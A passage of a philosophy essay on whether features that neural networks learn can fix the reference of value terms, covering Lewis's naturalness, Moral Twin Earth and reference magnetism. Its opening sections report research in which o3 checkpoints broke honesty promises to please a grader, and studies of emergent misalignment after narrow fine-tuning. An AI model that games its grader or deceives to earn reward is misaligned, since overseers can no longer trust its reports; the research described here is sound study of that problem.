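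Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two by training two copies of a model on different invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers avoided putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

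They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The models were checkpoints saved during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. This part of o3's training aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
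|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A positive difference means that the model gave more weight to the grader's supposed wishes than to the leadership's. A difference near zero is ambiguous, because the model could have ignored both parties or weighted them equally. Further tests by Højmark and colleagues reduce this ambiguity. Across 14 coding evaluations, they measured preferences on neutral matters of style, such as the use of double quotation marks. Later training checkpoints increasingly favored the grader, while comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little. The size of the trend varied across evaluations.

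Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests of its code.

When the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader, the model's conduct changed too. This is good causal evidence that the late checkpoints responded to approval. But the test can't show how much a model's ordinary honesty depends on approval, a limit it shares with the pictures of cats with elephants' skin. Højmark and colleagues also measured conduct, not internal activity, so "what the grader rewards" may not correspond to any single direction or neuron.

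They expect further reinforcement learning to strengthen the tendency, because following the grader scores well in many training environments. They also argue that more varied training, the usual remedy for a shortcut, may not remove this one, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments can score as well as one that does what its developers intended.

Moving the stars and moons around during training would make their position useless as a shortcut, but the grader's verdict predicts the reward in every environment, even when the tasks vary. On the compression account, a rule for working out what the grader wants may take many bits, but the model can use it for every task, so more variety might even favour it. This advantage comes from how developers set up training, so it doesn't make approval by a grader a natural property.

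### Bad advice that spreads

Other research suggests that language models have a general category of bad conduct and can easily use it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts, even ones as simple as "I am bored". Training on matched sets of harmless examples did not have this effect. Later studies produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

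The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "do bad things". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that models reach the general solution more easily than the narrow one. If the broad rule is easier to adopt, the model must already represent something that insecure code has in common with harmful answers to bored users.

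Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model learn the narrow rule instead of the broad one by training it on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule made the model's answers clearly better on other topics without worsening its fit to the financial data. In most of their comparisons across models and datasets, misalignment grew as the model fitted the narrow data more closely. These results are what one would expect if the broad rule were easier to learn, though the schedule search covered only one model and one dataset.

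Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) in models that included some with emergent misalignment. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had already acquired, which also fits the idea of an existing category.

But the category may not be badness. For one dataset, Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Good chemistry answers can't teach a model to be bad, so a likelier explanation is that any narrow training partly overwrites earlier safety training, and that bad answers increase the misalignment further. The difference in misalignment between the two sets is then a fairer measure of an evaluative feature's effect than the total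 misalignment, although votes may also reflect style or clarity.

The effect also varies across questions, whereas simply turning up a general feature for badness might be expected to affect them all about equally. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterward. The original pre-trained model's scores on the same questions correlated with the later scores at only about 0.3. How a model already represents a question therefore matters, but different fine-tuning data also led to different results.

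The feature may instead concern the speaker. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found that a feature for a toxic persona best predicted emergent misalignment. A villain in a novel gives bad advice to people with financial questions and to people who are bored, so a model that learned to imitate such a speaker would behave badly in many fields. The model would have learned a category of characters, and people's idea of a villain includes much besides harm. The paper also mentions a finding that training on aesthetic preferences alone can cause emergent misalignment.

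Their own experiments test how easily the change reverses. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular intervals they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. Misalignment rose quickly in the first phase. In the second, about 40 examples of safe advice removed most of it, and in one version the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

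The safe answers in this experiment were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. The original result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed for a single evaluative feature that a few examples could switch on or off. Rao and colleagues still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their finding weakens the evidence for an easy switch back more than it weakens the evidence that the effects of narrow training spread.

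They also found that although the misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, their scores changed little on StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests. This is evidence against a single feature governing everything people call harmful, unless refusing a request depends on a separate mechanism.

Both studies used language models to score the answers. These judges learned their standards from human writing and human ratings, as did the models they scored. When fine-tuning lowers a model's scores across many subjects, it shows that the model and the judge group the same answers together. On Moral Twin Earth, researchers could train both models on the writing of the community that uses "good" differently from ours. After fine-tuning, advice that this community calls bad might spread across just as many subjects, and the judge would also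 class it as bad, even though the two communities disagree about which advice is bad.

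## Arguments from network simplicity to eligibility

When two models class the same answers as bad, they may share a category without its being the one that "bad" refers to. An argument from simplicity would offer a reason to trust what networks find. It runs as follows:

1. Among the functions that fit its training data, a network tends to learn one that is simple for it.
2. What is simple for a network tends to be natural.
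3. So the features a network learns tend to be natural.
4. A property's eligibility comes from its naturalness.
5. So the features a network learns tend to be eligible.

The experiments support step 1 for most standard designs, and step 4 is Lewis's view. Step 2 is the doubtful one.

Step 2 could mean that when several functions fit the same labels, the one that is simplest for the network is usually the most natural. The argument needs only this claim. Choosing among such functions resembles choosing between green and grue, where use fits both candidates and something else has to decide between them. Step 2 could also mean that most functions that are simple for a network are natural, but this stronger claim is false, because any weighted sum of pixels is simple for a network and most such sums correspond to nothing in the scene.

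### The language objection

Lewis ranks properties by how simply they can be defined in perfectly natural terms. A network's simplicity measure instead takes the network's inputs as its basic terms, and the architecture determines how those terms can combine. The two measures can therefore rank the same properties differently.

A staircase has a light switch at each end, and the light is on when the switches are in different positions. Let *a* be 1 when the downstairs switch is up, *b* be 1 when the upstairs switch is up, and *c* be 1 when the light is on.

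| Downstairs switch up (*a*) | Upstairs switch up (*b*) | Light on (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns determine the third: *c* is true exactly when *a* and *b* differ, and *b* is true exactly when *a* and *c* differ. An engineer who records *a* and *b* therefore keeps the same information as one who records *a* and *c*.

With *a* and *b* as inputs, "the upstairs switch is up" just copies an input. It has degree 1 and average sensitivity 1, and a single unit with random weights computes it with probability 1/12, as in the earlier example. "The light is on" has degree 2 and average sensitivity 2, and a single unit can't compute it. With *a* and *c* as inputs, the two properties swap values on all these measures. A sensible engineer might choose either encoding, since a light meter is as easy to install as a switch sensor, so this example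 is less artificial than grue can look.

The choice affects what networks learn. Suppose two networks, each with a hidden layer, learn the word "zib" from examples in which the downstairs switch is always down. In these examples, the upstairs switch is up exactly when the light is on, and the trainers call the cases where both are true zib. One network receives the positions of the two switches (*a* and *b*), and the other receives the position of the downstairs switch and the state of the light (*a* and *c*). Because *a* is always 0 in training, its weights stay near their small starting values. When the downstairs switch later goes up, the first network will usually apply "zib" when the upstairs switch is up, and the second when the light is on. When *a* is 1, *b* and *c* are always opposite, so these two rules give opposite answers in every new case.

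If being simpler for a network guaranteed being more natural, the switch property would be both more and less natural than the light property, which no single ranking allows. Simplicity for one network is therefore at most evidence of naturalness, and the evidence from these two networks cancels out unless there is a reason to trust one encoding more than the other.

Lewis recognized this problem in a passage quoted in *Strong Determinism* (2022). He takes a theory and invents a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory holds, which reduces the theory to a single axiom, "everything is F". To prevent this, Lewis measured simplicity only in perfectly natural terms. His account of simplicity therefore presupposes naturalness, which the argument about networks tries to derive from simplicity. That argument could succeed if a network's inputs were perfectly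 natural properties, but nobody counts pixel intensities or word fragments as perfectly natural.

The same recoding causes trouble for naturalness itself. Two of Lewis's conditions are that everything depends on the perfectly natural properties and that these properties are independent of one another. Dorr and Hawthorne point out that if one set of properties meets both conditions, many others do too. Their example replaces F and G with "F if and only if G" and "F if and only if not G", which can't be quite right because each is the negation of the other. But keeping F and replacing only G with "F if and only if G" does work, and apart from a negation this is the staircase recoding. Lewis's other conditions, such as the links to similarity and to laws of nature, therefore have to single out the right set.

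One answer to the language objection is that large differences in simplicity keep the same direction when the language changes. The lengths of a task's shortest programs in two general programming languages differ by no more than the length of a translator between them. If a translator takes 200 bits in each direction, and one task's shortest program is more than 400 bits shorter than another's in one language, it is also shorter in the other language. But green and grue differ by far less than 400 bits, and translators for odd languages can be of any length. Networks also aren't general programming languages, as their trouble with parity shows.

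*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) proposes restricting the languages instead. Anyone can write a theory as Ξ = 0, where the new symbol Ξ contains all its assumptions. But scientists also have to measure a theory's basic quantities, and they report each result as a central value with an error bar. Scorzato argues that nobody could measure Ξ this way for realistic theories. A theory's complexity is then the length of its shortest formulation in directly measurable quantities.

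This excludes the most contrived vocabularies, but it doesn't help with the staircase, where instruments can measure all three quantities. A camera measures pixel intensities directly, but that doesn't make them natural. Scorzato aims to describe how scientists choose between theories, and a good description of that needn't rank properties by naturalness.

### What good predictions can establish

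The success of neural networks might still support step 2. Networks prefer simple functions and predict new cases well, and it would be odd if categories that predict so well had nothing to do with real divisions in the world. But Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the inference from simplicity to good prediction is itself missing a step.

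The classical theory of machine learning does include theorems about simplicity, but they concern a whole class of functions. In the easiest case, the class has *M* functions and the training set has *m* random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the training data and the true error rate differ, for every function in the class at once, by at most

√( ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*m*) )

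With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 2.3 percentage points. The formula depends on how many functions there are, not on what they are like, so a thousand functions with long, patternless definitions get the same guarantee as a thousand with short ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues strongly emphasize this point.

Guarantees of this kind don't cover large networks. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks can fit randomly chosen labels almost perfectly, so they can learn an enormous class of functions. With 64 examples and a class containing all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits, the formula allows a gap of 85 points, so it guarantees almost nothing.

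Researchers therefore turned to the simplicity of the single function that training selects, such as its smoothness or description length. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any such property to good generalisation. They doubt that a robust one is possible, because the simplicity of a single function depends on the encoding. Counting adjustable numbers is no better, since the curves sin(α*x*) have only one, α, yet adjusting it can fit any pattern of yes-or-no labels on any number of well-placed points. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that researchers now appeal to "simplicity" where they used to rely on a theorem.

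Some error limits do apply to single functions. The limit that Valle Pérez and colleagues derived for handwritten digits depends on a prior, and it is tight only if the prior assigns high probability to functions that fit the actual labels. A prior that favours grue gives an equally valid limit. The labels determine which limit is useful, so favouring one prior over the other requires an assumption about the world.

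Sterkenburg and colleagues describe three ways to supply the missing assumption, and they have different consequences for eligibility.

The boldest assumption is that the world is simple. The philosopher E. K. Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a sweeping assumption hard to believe. They add that the success of machine learning might be evidence for a simple world, but that this reverses the explanation they are looking for. Even if the assumption is true, it doesn't establish step 2, because laws can be short in the language of physics while the property of being a cat is extremely complicated in the language of pixels.

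Alternatively, the data may be simple because people decide what to photograph, how to sort the pictures and which ones to throw away. These choices can leave simple patterns in the data without anyone inserting them by hand. If so, a feature may be simple for a network partly because it matches the categories of the people who did the sorting. That would connect the feature to human use but would not make it natural.

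The most modest option is to defend each bias only for a particular domain. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that facts about the world give photographs of it distinctive statistical correlations, which deep networks are well suited to exploit. This option has the best evidence, since the usual activation functions suit images much better than tabular data. It would make simplicity for a network a guide to naturalness in only some domains. Applying it to value terms would require a comparable account of the texts in which people praise and blame.

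A property can also be good for prediction without being very natural. Dorr and Hawthorne discuss Weatherson's argument for this. Green supports predictions well, though it is far from perfectly natural. Being an electron is very natural, but observing that some electrons do something supports the conclusion that all electrons do it only for someone who already has reason to think that electrons are a natural kind. Dorr and Hawthorne reply that the argument relies on too simple an account of how naturalness bears on prediction. Nobody has yet worked out a better account in detail, so good prediction remains at most suggestive evidence of naturalness.

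### Designs that suit the world

The best reply to the language objection is that successful encodings and architectures are not arbitrary. There are 2^(2^*n*) yes-or-no functions of *n* bits, so a typical one takes 2^*n* bits to specify. For *n* above 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe, so no network could learn a typical function. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that networks succeed because the functions people care about are very atypical. These functions tend to have properties common in physics, including locality (things directly affect only their neighbours), symmetry (the same rules hold everywhere) and compositionality (complex things consist of simpler parts).

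For example, in a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, a rule that assigns a separate weight to every pair of pixels needs 523,776 weights. If only neighbouring pixels interact, it needs 1,984. If the rule is also the same everywhere in the image, it needs two, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical ones. Convolutional networks build in both restrictions by using small filters shared across the image.

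Suppose someone scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way. The scrambled images contain all the original information, just as *a* and *c* contain all the information in *a* and *b*. But the neighbouring pairs are now scattered across the image, so the rule with two weights no longer works. The ordinary arrangement is better than the scrambled one because objects have connected surfaces and cameras preserve which parts are next to each other, and neither fact depends on anyone's vocabulary.

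Depth can save even more. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer needs 2^*n* units to multiply *n* numbers, which is over a million for 20 numbers. A deeper network can multiply the numbers in pairs, then repeatedly multiply the results in pairs. For 20 numbers, that takes 19 multiplications with about four units each, or about 76 units. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) named locality and compositionality as the two key principles of deep learning.

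Symmetry also gives a reason to prefer green to grue. No particular date appears in the known laws of physics, and a network that applied the same rule at every date could not compute grue. Engineers who built this symmetry into a network would be copying a feature of the laws. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before *t*, green afterwards) might object that what counts as the same rule depends on the vocabulary, but that objection would undermine physics as much as machine learning.

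A network with several layers can also make up for a poor encoding. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a hypothetical programming language in which some odd function F is basic and multiplication isn't. A normal programmer would switch languages, or else define multiplication once and then ignore F. A network can likewise compute a feature once and reuse it. Suppose it receives *a* and *c* and has to compare them to work out *b*, where copying a signal takes 1 bit and comparing two signals takes 10. Twenty tasks that depend on *b* would take 200 bits if the network computed *b* separately for each, but only 30 if it computed *b* once in a hidden layer and copied it. After such training, *b* is simple for the later layers despite the encoding, but it is simple because of the training tasks, which people usually choose.

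These points rescue part of step 2. A design that respects locality and symmetry will avoid many gerrymandered properties, which fits the orbit experiments, where built-in assumptions about smoothness and locality helped a network to represent force. But locality and symmetry rarely decide between close rivals. Being a dog, having fur and having floppy ears all respect the symmetries of physics, as do being harmful and being offensive, so ruling out properties like grue doesn't settle which of them a word refers to. Batterman and Woodward object that a preference for simple polynomials doesn't explain how networks get from pixels to functions that detect things the size of dogs.

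### Shortcuts may be natural

A feature can be the wrong one for a human word and still mark a real division. Networks take shortcuts, such as classifying animals by texture and X-rays by hospital, and critics of step 2 can argue from these that what is simple for a network is often unnatural. This objection confuses being the wrong feature for a word with being an unnatural one.

ResNet-50 classified the picture of a cat with an elephant's skin by its texture. That texture comes from folds and cracks in the hide, which biologists can study and explain. But the elephant species has blurred boundaries in evolutionary history, and a definition of "elephant" in terms of physics would be extremely long. If naturalness is measured by length of definition, as Lewis proposes, the texture may well be more natural than the species.

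Another of Lewis's principles suggests the opposite. As Dorr and Hawthorne state it, the more natural a property is, the more it makes for similarity among the things that share it. Elephants are alike in their anatomy, ancestry and behaviour, whereas an elephant and an armchair covered in elephant hide have little in common besides texture. Dorr and Hawthorne also give reasons to doubt that any single ranking satisfies all of Lewis's principles, so it isn't clear that the network learned the less natural property.

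The network didn't match people's use. People nearly always went by the shape, so if "elephant" referred to the texture, nearly all of their verdicts on these pictures would be false. Lewis balances fit with use against eligibility, and texture fits use worse than shape does, whether or not it is also less eligible.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, draws a finer distinction between four kinds of feature that a network might use to tell sweaters from shoes: their shapes, which help to define them; cues that people also use, such as shoelaces; cues that people ignore, such as a texture typical of sweaters; and accidents of the dataset, such as the background. Only the accidents are spurious, and networks can't be relying on those alone, because engineers routinely reuse trained networks for new tasks with excellent results. Freiesleben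 speculates that, for pure prediction, there are many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

Many well-known shortcuts don't match how the relevant term is used. Which hospital took an X-ray, for example, is a fact with real causes and effects, but it isn't pneumonia. Some shortcuts, such as the list of random watermarks and the rule "top right or bottom left", are counterexamples to step 2 because they are gerrymandered on any plausible ranking. Others may be artefacts in Buckner's sense.

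### Could simplicity be eligibility for a network?

Someone who gives up step 2 could still keep a version of the conclusion by dropping naturalness and holding that a property is eligible for a network just because it is simple for that network. This would be a case of parochial eligibility, for which Williams gives a general recipe.

The recipe is to choose a base language L, measure each property by the length of its shortest definition in L, and weigh that length against use. Each choice of L gives a different relation between words and things, which Williams calls reference-L. Lewis's base language names only perfectly natural properties. Williams doubts that shoes, string and sealing wax can be defined in microphysical terms, so he considers more familiar base languages, such as English or the combined vocabulary of physics, chemistry and biology.

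English causes several difficulties. It includes words like "refers", which makes the account circular. It also favours English speakers' distinctions. Suppose another community has a colour word that covers most of what we call green, but extends further into blue and stops sooner towards yellow. Its boundaries would be hard to state in English, so the account would tend to interpret the word as meaning our green, despite the evidence of how the community uses it. And English has no words for the basic properties of a world made of entirely different stuff. Williams suggests removing confused terms and words about meaning, and adding terms for all the neighbouring shades. He also suggests that beings in a world so different from ours may not refer in our sense, but stand in some analogous relation to their surroundings.

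For a network, the base language could consist of its inputs and whatever its architecture can build from them. The length of a definition could be −log₂ P(*f*), the length of the function's code word in the earlier coding argument. This measure has some advantages over Lewis's. Researchers can estimate it by sampling, at least for small networks and common functions. It isn't circular, because it's defined without words about meaning. It also doesn't depend on whether green has a finite definition in physics.

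The main problem with making eligibility relative to each network is the loss of shared reference. The two staircase networks learned "zib" from the same trainers and the same examples, but the word would refer to the switch being up in one and to the light being on in the other. When one applied "zib" and the other didn't, each would be right about a different property, so they wouldn't be disagreeing. A language that people shared with a dozen models could have a dozen reference relations. Even changing how a model splits text into tokens might change what its words refer to without changing its answers on any test.

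More examples would reduce this problem. A few cases with the downstairs switch up would have settled what the trainers meant, and the networks would have learned the same property. But philosophers introduced eligibility for cases where use fits several candidate referents equally well, and in those cases network-relative eligibility selects different referents for different networks.

Another problem is that too few of a network's outputs would count as mistakes. Lewis's view allows for mistakes like Newton's about mass, because there is a natural property for the word to refer to. If whatever is easiest for a network is most eligible for it, then a shortcut is a strong candidate for what its outputs mean. The X-ray network's "pneumonia" might then refer largely to the hospital system, and many of its false alarms would count as correct, even though a doctor needs to be able to say that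 the network was wrong about pneumonia.

Williams's partial remedy for human languages is to use the best available revision of the base language. Once physicists have distinguished rest mass from relativistic mass, we can use the improved language to assign a referent to Newton's confused term "mass". An improved network could in principle do the same for an earlier one. But someone has to decide what counts as an improvement, and simplicity for the network can't be the standard, because each network scores well by its own measure of simplicity.

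Simplicity for a network may still be a reasonable basis for describing what its internal states represent, when nobody else has to share them. For a word in a public language, the obvious parochial standard is what its speakers find simple or salient. Simplicity for a network then matters only to the extent that it resembles simplicity or salience for those speakers.

### Why naturalness should matter

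Williams allows that the choice of a base language may be largely a matter of convention, which raises the question of what makes Lewis's special. Dasgupta calls this the "problem of missing value" in *Realism and the Absence of Value* and raises it for all metaphysics built on notions like naturalness.

Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, explains Dasgupta's challenge using two invented terms. Properties like grue and bleen are "shmatural", and "shmeference" is a relation just like reference except that it favours shmatural properties. A follower of Lewis can say that reference by its nature favours natural properties. But shmeference equally by its nature favours shmatural ones, so why should anyone care more about reference? If the answer is that this is just what we mean by "reference" or by "ought", another community could mean something else. Dasgupta concludes that we should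 consider returning to Goodman's view, on which the world has no built-in categories and we project our own.

Shmatural properties are less far-fetched than they sound, because the two staircase networks would be easy to build and each has its own ranking of the same two properties. Dasgupta's question is what would make a third ranking, by naturalness, better than either of these.

Sider answers with an account of objectivity. Some bars serve apple liqueur in a V-shaped glass and call it a martini. Whether this drink is really a martini doesn't seem to be an objective question, because English speakers could have used "martini" either way and the word would have served the same purpose. Suppose, however, that there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars, and define "lithium-minus" as lithium with that atom left out. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus.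 The sentence is still objectively true, because lithium-minus is a much less natural property than lithium. On Sider's account, a sentence is objective unless its truth value changes under another meaning that could serve the same purpose and is at least as natural.

The same test applies to "scientists ought to look for laws stated in natural terms". The sentence would be false if "ought" had a meaning built from shmatural properties. But that meaning is far less natural than the actual one, so it doesn't make the sentence less objective.

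Sider also sketches why scientists ought to look for such laws. He argues that the search tends to succeed because the world contains many true and simple generalisations in natural terms. He suggests in a footnote that reasonable starting beliefs may have biases that evolution gave us because generalisations of this kind are true. Similarly, engineers could have kept architectures whose biases made them work for the same reason. This would give a network's bias some of the same standing as ours, but only if the bias does favour natural properties, which is the claim made in step 2 and is assumed here.

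The reply uses naturalness to defend the importance of naturalness. Sider admits that it might not convince Dasgupta and aims only to show that a believer in naturalness can reasonably stay unconvinced by the challenge. It succeeds, but it gives an undecided reader little reason to believe in naturalness. Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, argues that Dasgupta and other anti-realists face a similar challenge. If so, the challenge doesn't favour either side.

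Williams takes a position in between, drawing on the philosopher Hartry Field. Permuting what words refer to can leave the truth conditions of whole sentences unchanged, so preferring ordinary reference to a permuted relation may be a convention, like driving on the left. But some conventions are better than others, and a rule that made drivers change sides at midday would be terrible. Williams holds that ordinary reference is better because it is simpler, but recognises that this judgment also depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

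If Sider is right, the natural properties outrank whatever is simple for a given network, and step 2 is a factual claim that needs evidence for each kind of network and data. If Dasgupta is right, there is no independent ranking for a network to match, so the trainers of the staircase networks would have to decide what they want the word "zib" for. If they want to save electricity, they need a word for the light being on, and only the network that received the light reading learned one.

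## What learned features can contribute to the reference of value terms

People use value terms to decide what to do and to judge what others have done. Two groups can use the same word in these ways but apply it to different things. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether such groups are talking about the same property, and the answer affects what a network's features could contribute to the word's reference.

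### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth to argue against Richard Boyd's theory that, roughly, a moral term refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it, as contact with H₂O regulates the use of "water".

Moral Twin Earth is a planet much like ours whose inhabitants also use the word "good". On both planets, people try to do what they call good and resent those who don't. Suppose the property that regulates the word on Earth is maximising happiness, and on Moral Twin Earth it is the Kantian property of acting on a principle one could will everyone to follow. A surgeon could kill one innocent patient to save five others. Someone from Earth says that killing the patient would be good, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says that it wouldn't.

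If the causal theory is right, both speakers are telling the truth about different properties, so they don't disagree. Horgan and Timmons think they clearly do. By contrast, if the clear liquid called "water" on another planet turned out to be a different chemical, visitors would conclude that the word meant something different there, and they would have nothing left to argue about.

*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (Väyrynen 2018) argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the objection, because the theory also puts an epistemic constraint on reference. Roughly, the causes of people's usage must tend to make their beliefs about the property more accurate. Other philosophers doubt that intuitions about an imaginary language are good evidence, since they rest on rarely stated assumptions about what it takes to understand a word. Still, the case shows that use alone won't make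 the two planets' moral terms refer to the same property, because each planet's usage best fits a different one.

### Moral properties as magnets

Lewis's toy theory balances use against eligibility, so eligibility might give the two planets' words a shared referent even if use doesn't. Suppose people on each planet judge the same 100 acts. They agree about most of them, because cruelty and theft usually fail both planets' standards. On each planet, the property that regulates the word fits 98 of the verdicts, and the property that regulates the other planet's word fits 80. Going by use alone, the two words refer to different properties.

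Now suppose that the Kantian property is more natural, and that the happiness property loses 25 points for being less eligible. On Earth, the happiness property scores 98 − 25 = 73, against 80 for the Kantian one. On Moral Twin Earth, the happiness property scores 55, against 98. Both words now refer to the Kantian property, and people on Earth have several false beliefs about it. Any penalty above 18 points gives this result. If the happiness property were more natural by the same margin, both words would refer to it instead.

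Mark van Roojen proposed a solution like this in 2006, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson defended one more fully in 2016. Edwards argues in *The Eligibility of Ethical Naturalism* that eligibility could rescue modified versions of two leading naturalist accounts of moral terms.

If moral words tend to refer to the simplest candidate property, as moral magnetism holds, then a moral theory with a single standard, such as utilitarianism, has an advantage over one with a list of separate duties before anyone has discussed any cases. This may be acceptable, since scientists also prefer simple theories, but anyone who adopts moral magnetism to explain moral disagreement also favors the simpler theories in that disagreement.

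### Very long definitions

On Lewis's measure, more natural properties have shorter definitions. A definition of "wrong" in the vocabulary of physics would be enormous, because it would have to cover people, intentions and promises. Pruss (2014) argues in *Reference magnetism and anti-reductionism* that this leaves the word without a definite referent.

Suppose the definition takes 1,000,000 connectives. Pruss builds a rival by joining a simple physical truth to a clause that hardly ever matters. The rival takes 1,000,001 connectives and fits people's verdicts about as well, and anyone can make thousands more in the same way. A strict count still favours the original by one connective. But Lewis left it vague how use and eligibility should be weighed against each other, so a difference of one connective can't decide between candidates that also differ slightly in fit.

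The philosopher Brian Cutter replied that "table" and "mountain" have the same problem, so the measure is probably at fault. Pruss agrees that the problem is general but thinks it is harmless for tables, since it matters little whether a tree stump with a picnic on it is a table. But wrongness is supposed to override other considerations, and Pruss doubts it could if several properties were equally good candidates for what "wrong" refers to.

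The property a value term is meant to refer to may also have a much longer definition than rival candidates. For example, an answer's length is far easier to define in physical terms than whether the answer benefits its reader. The more weight eligibility has, the more it favours the wrong property, in this case length.

One response is that goodness or wrongness is perfectly natural and so needs no definition. This requires moral facts beyond the facts of physics, which many philosophers reject. It also does little to support the argument from networks, because a network builds all its features from pixels or tokens, so a property could be perfectly natural and still be complicated for every network anyone has built.

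Another solution is to stop measuring a property's eligibility by its distance from physics. Dunaway and McPherson count the basic properties of any serious science as perfectly natural, and regard moral theory as such a science. Van Roojen instead makes eligibility relative to a discipline, so the properties most eligible for a biologist's words may not be the most eligible for a physicist's.

Laura and François Schroeter worried that eligible properties would then be too common for eligibility to settle what a term refers to. *Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) develops this worry into a counterexample about a community of egoists who blame people and feel guilt as we do, but who think the right act is always the one that best serves the agent's own interests. Self-interest is plausibly a basic property in economics or psychology, so on Dunaway and McPherson's account it is as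 eligible as moral rightness. What the egoists' word "right" refers to then depends on which property better fits their use of it. If self-interest fits 98 of their 100 verdicts and rightness fits 60, the word refers to self-interest. In that case the egoists don't have a false moral theory and we don't disagree with them, which is the result that moral magnetism was meant to prevent.

Williams thinks this defect is structural. No matter what makes properties eligible, if another property of actions is as eligible as wrongness, some possible community mistakes it for wrongness. Van Roojen's version might avoid the defect, since the egoists are doing ethics and not economics. But the Schroeters point out that "engaged in ethics" already describes what people are thinking about, so a theory that uses it to explain reference may assume part of what it should explain.

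### Finding the referent from what people do with a concept

Williams prefers to start with interpretation, and holds that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which they respond best to their reasons in what they believe and do. An interpretation that attributes to someone a basic desire for a saucer of mud does badly by this standard, because nobody has a good reason to want one.

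Suppose Sally has a concept W. She blames an agent when she judges that the agent's act is W and that the agent has no excuse, and she doesn't blame the agent when she judges that the act isn't W. Sally is a utilitarian who has concluded after careful thought that acts are W when they fail to maximise happiness. Assume that she is mistaken and that Kant was right about wrongness. She judges that Harry's cheating in an exam is W and that his tactical voting is not.

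- If W means failing to maximise happiness, Sally's belief about which acts are W is true. But she then blames people directly for something that isn't, in itself, a good reason to blame anyone.
- If W means deceiving people for personal gain, her blaming Harry for the cheating makes sense. But her other habit doesn't, because an act that isn't deceitful may still be wrong in some other way, so she shouldn't stop blaming people on that ground.
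- If W means wrongness, both habits make sense.

W therefore refers to wrongness, even though Sally's theory of it is false. The same reasoning, which doesn't rely on naturalness, applies to the egoists and to people on both planets in the thought experiment, because they all connect the word to blame in the same way.

The argument needs moral premises, such as that wrongness without an excuse makes blame reasonable for everyone, whatever their aims. If moral reasons depend on a person's aims, only people who share the relevant aim are sure to refer to the same thing. Williams also accepts that Suzy is an exception. Unlike Sally, she didn't arrive at utilitarianism by reflection, and she treats any failure to maximise happiness as immediately and unshakeably W. No interpretation of W makes both this habit and her habit of blaming reasonable, so her W has no determinate referent.

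Naturalness has a smaller, derived role in determining reference. We use some concepts to generalise from observed cases to new ones, and we may have more reason to generalise about natural properties. If so, the best interpretation of someone who generalises about emeralds is that they are thinking about green, not grue. But happiness, self-interest and wrongness all support generalisations, so this preference for natural properties doesn't determine which of them a value term refers to.

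If Williams is right, what people do with the word "wrong" determines its referent, and no amount of simplicity inside a network can make a property the referent. Williams's method might extend to a language model's own concepts, if a model has reasons at all. An interpreter would look at what the model does after it classifies a request as harmful, such as refusing it or warning the user. A filter that only prints the word "harmful" does too little with the classification for it to refer to harm specifically.

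### Alternative concepts

Settling what a value term refers to may not settle what anyone should do. In *Reply to Critics*, Eklund imagines a community, the Others, who have a word that guides their actions exactly as "right" guides ours but applies to different acts. *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* calls two such concepts "conflicting alternatives" because they have the same action-guiding role but ascribe different properties.

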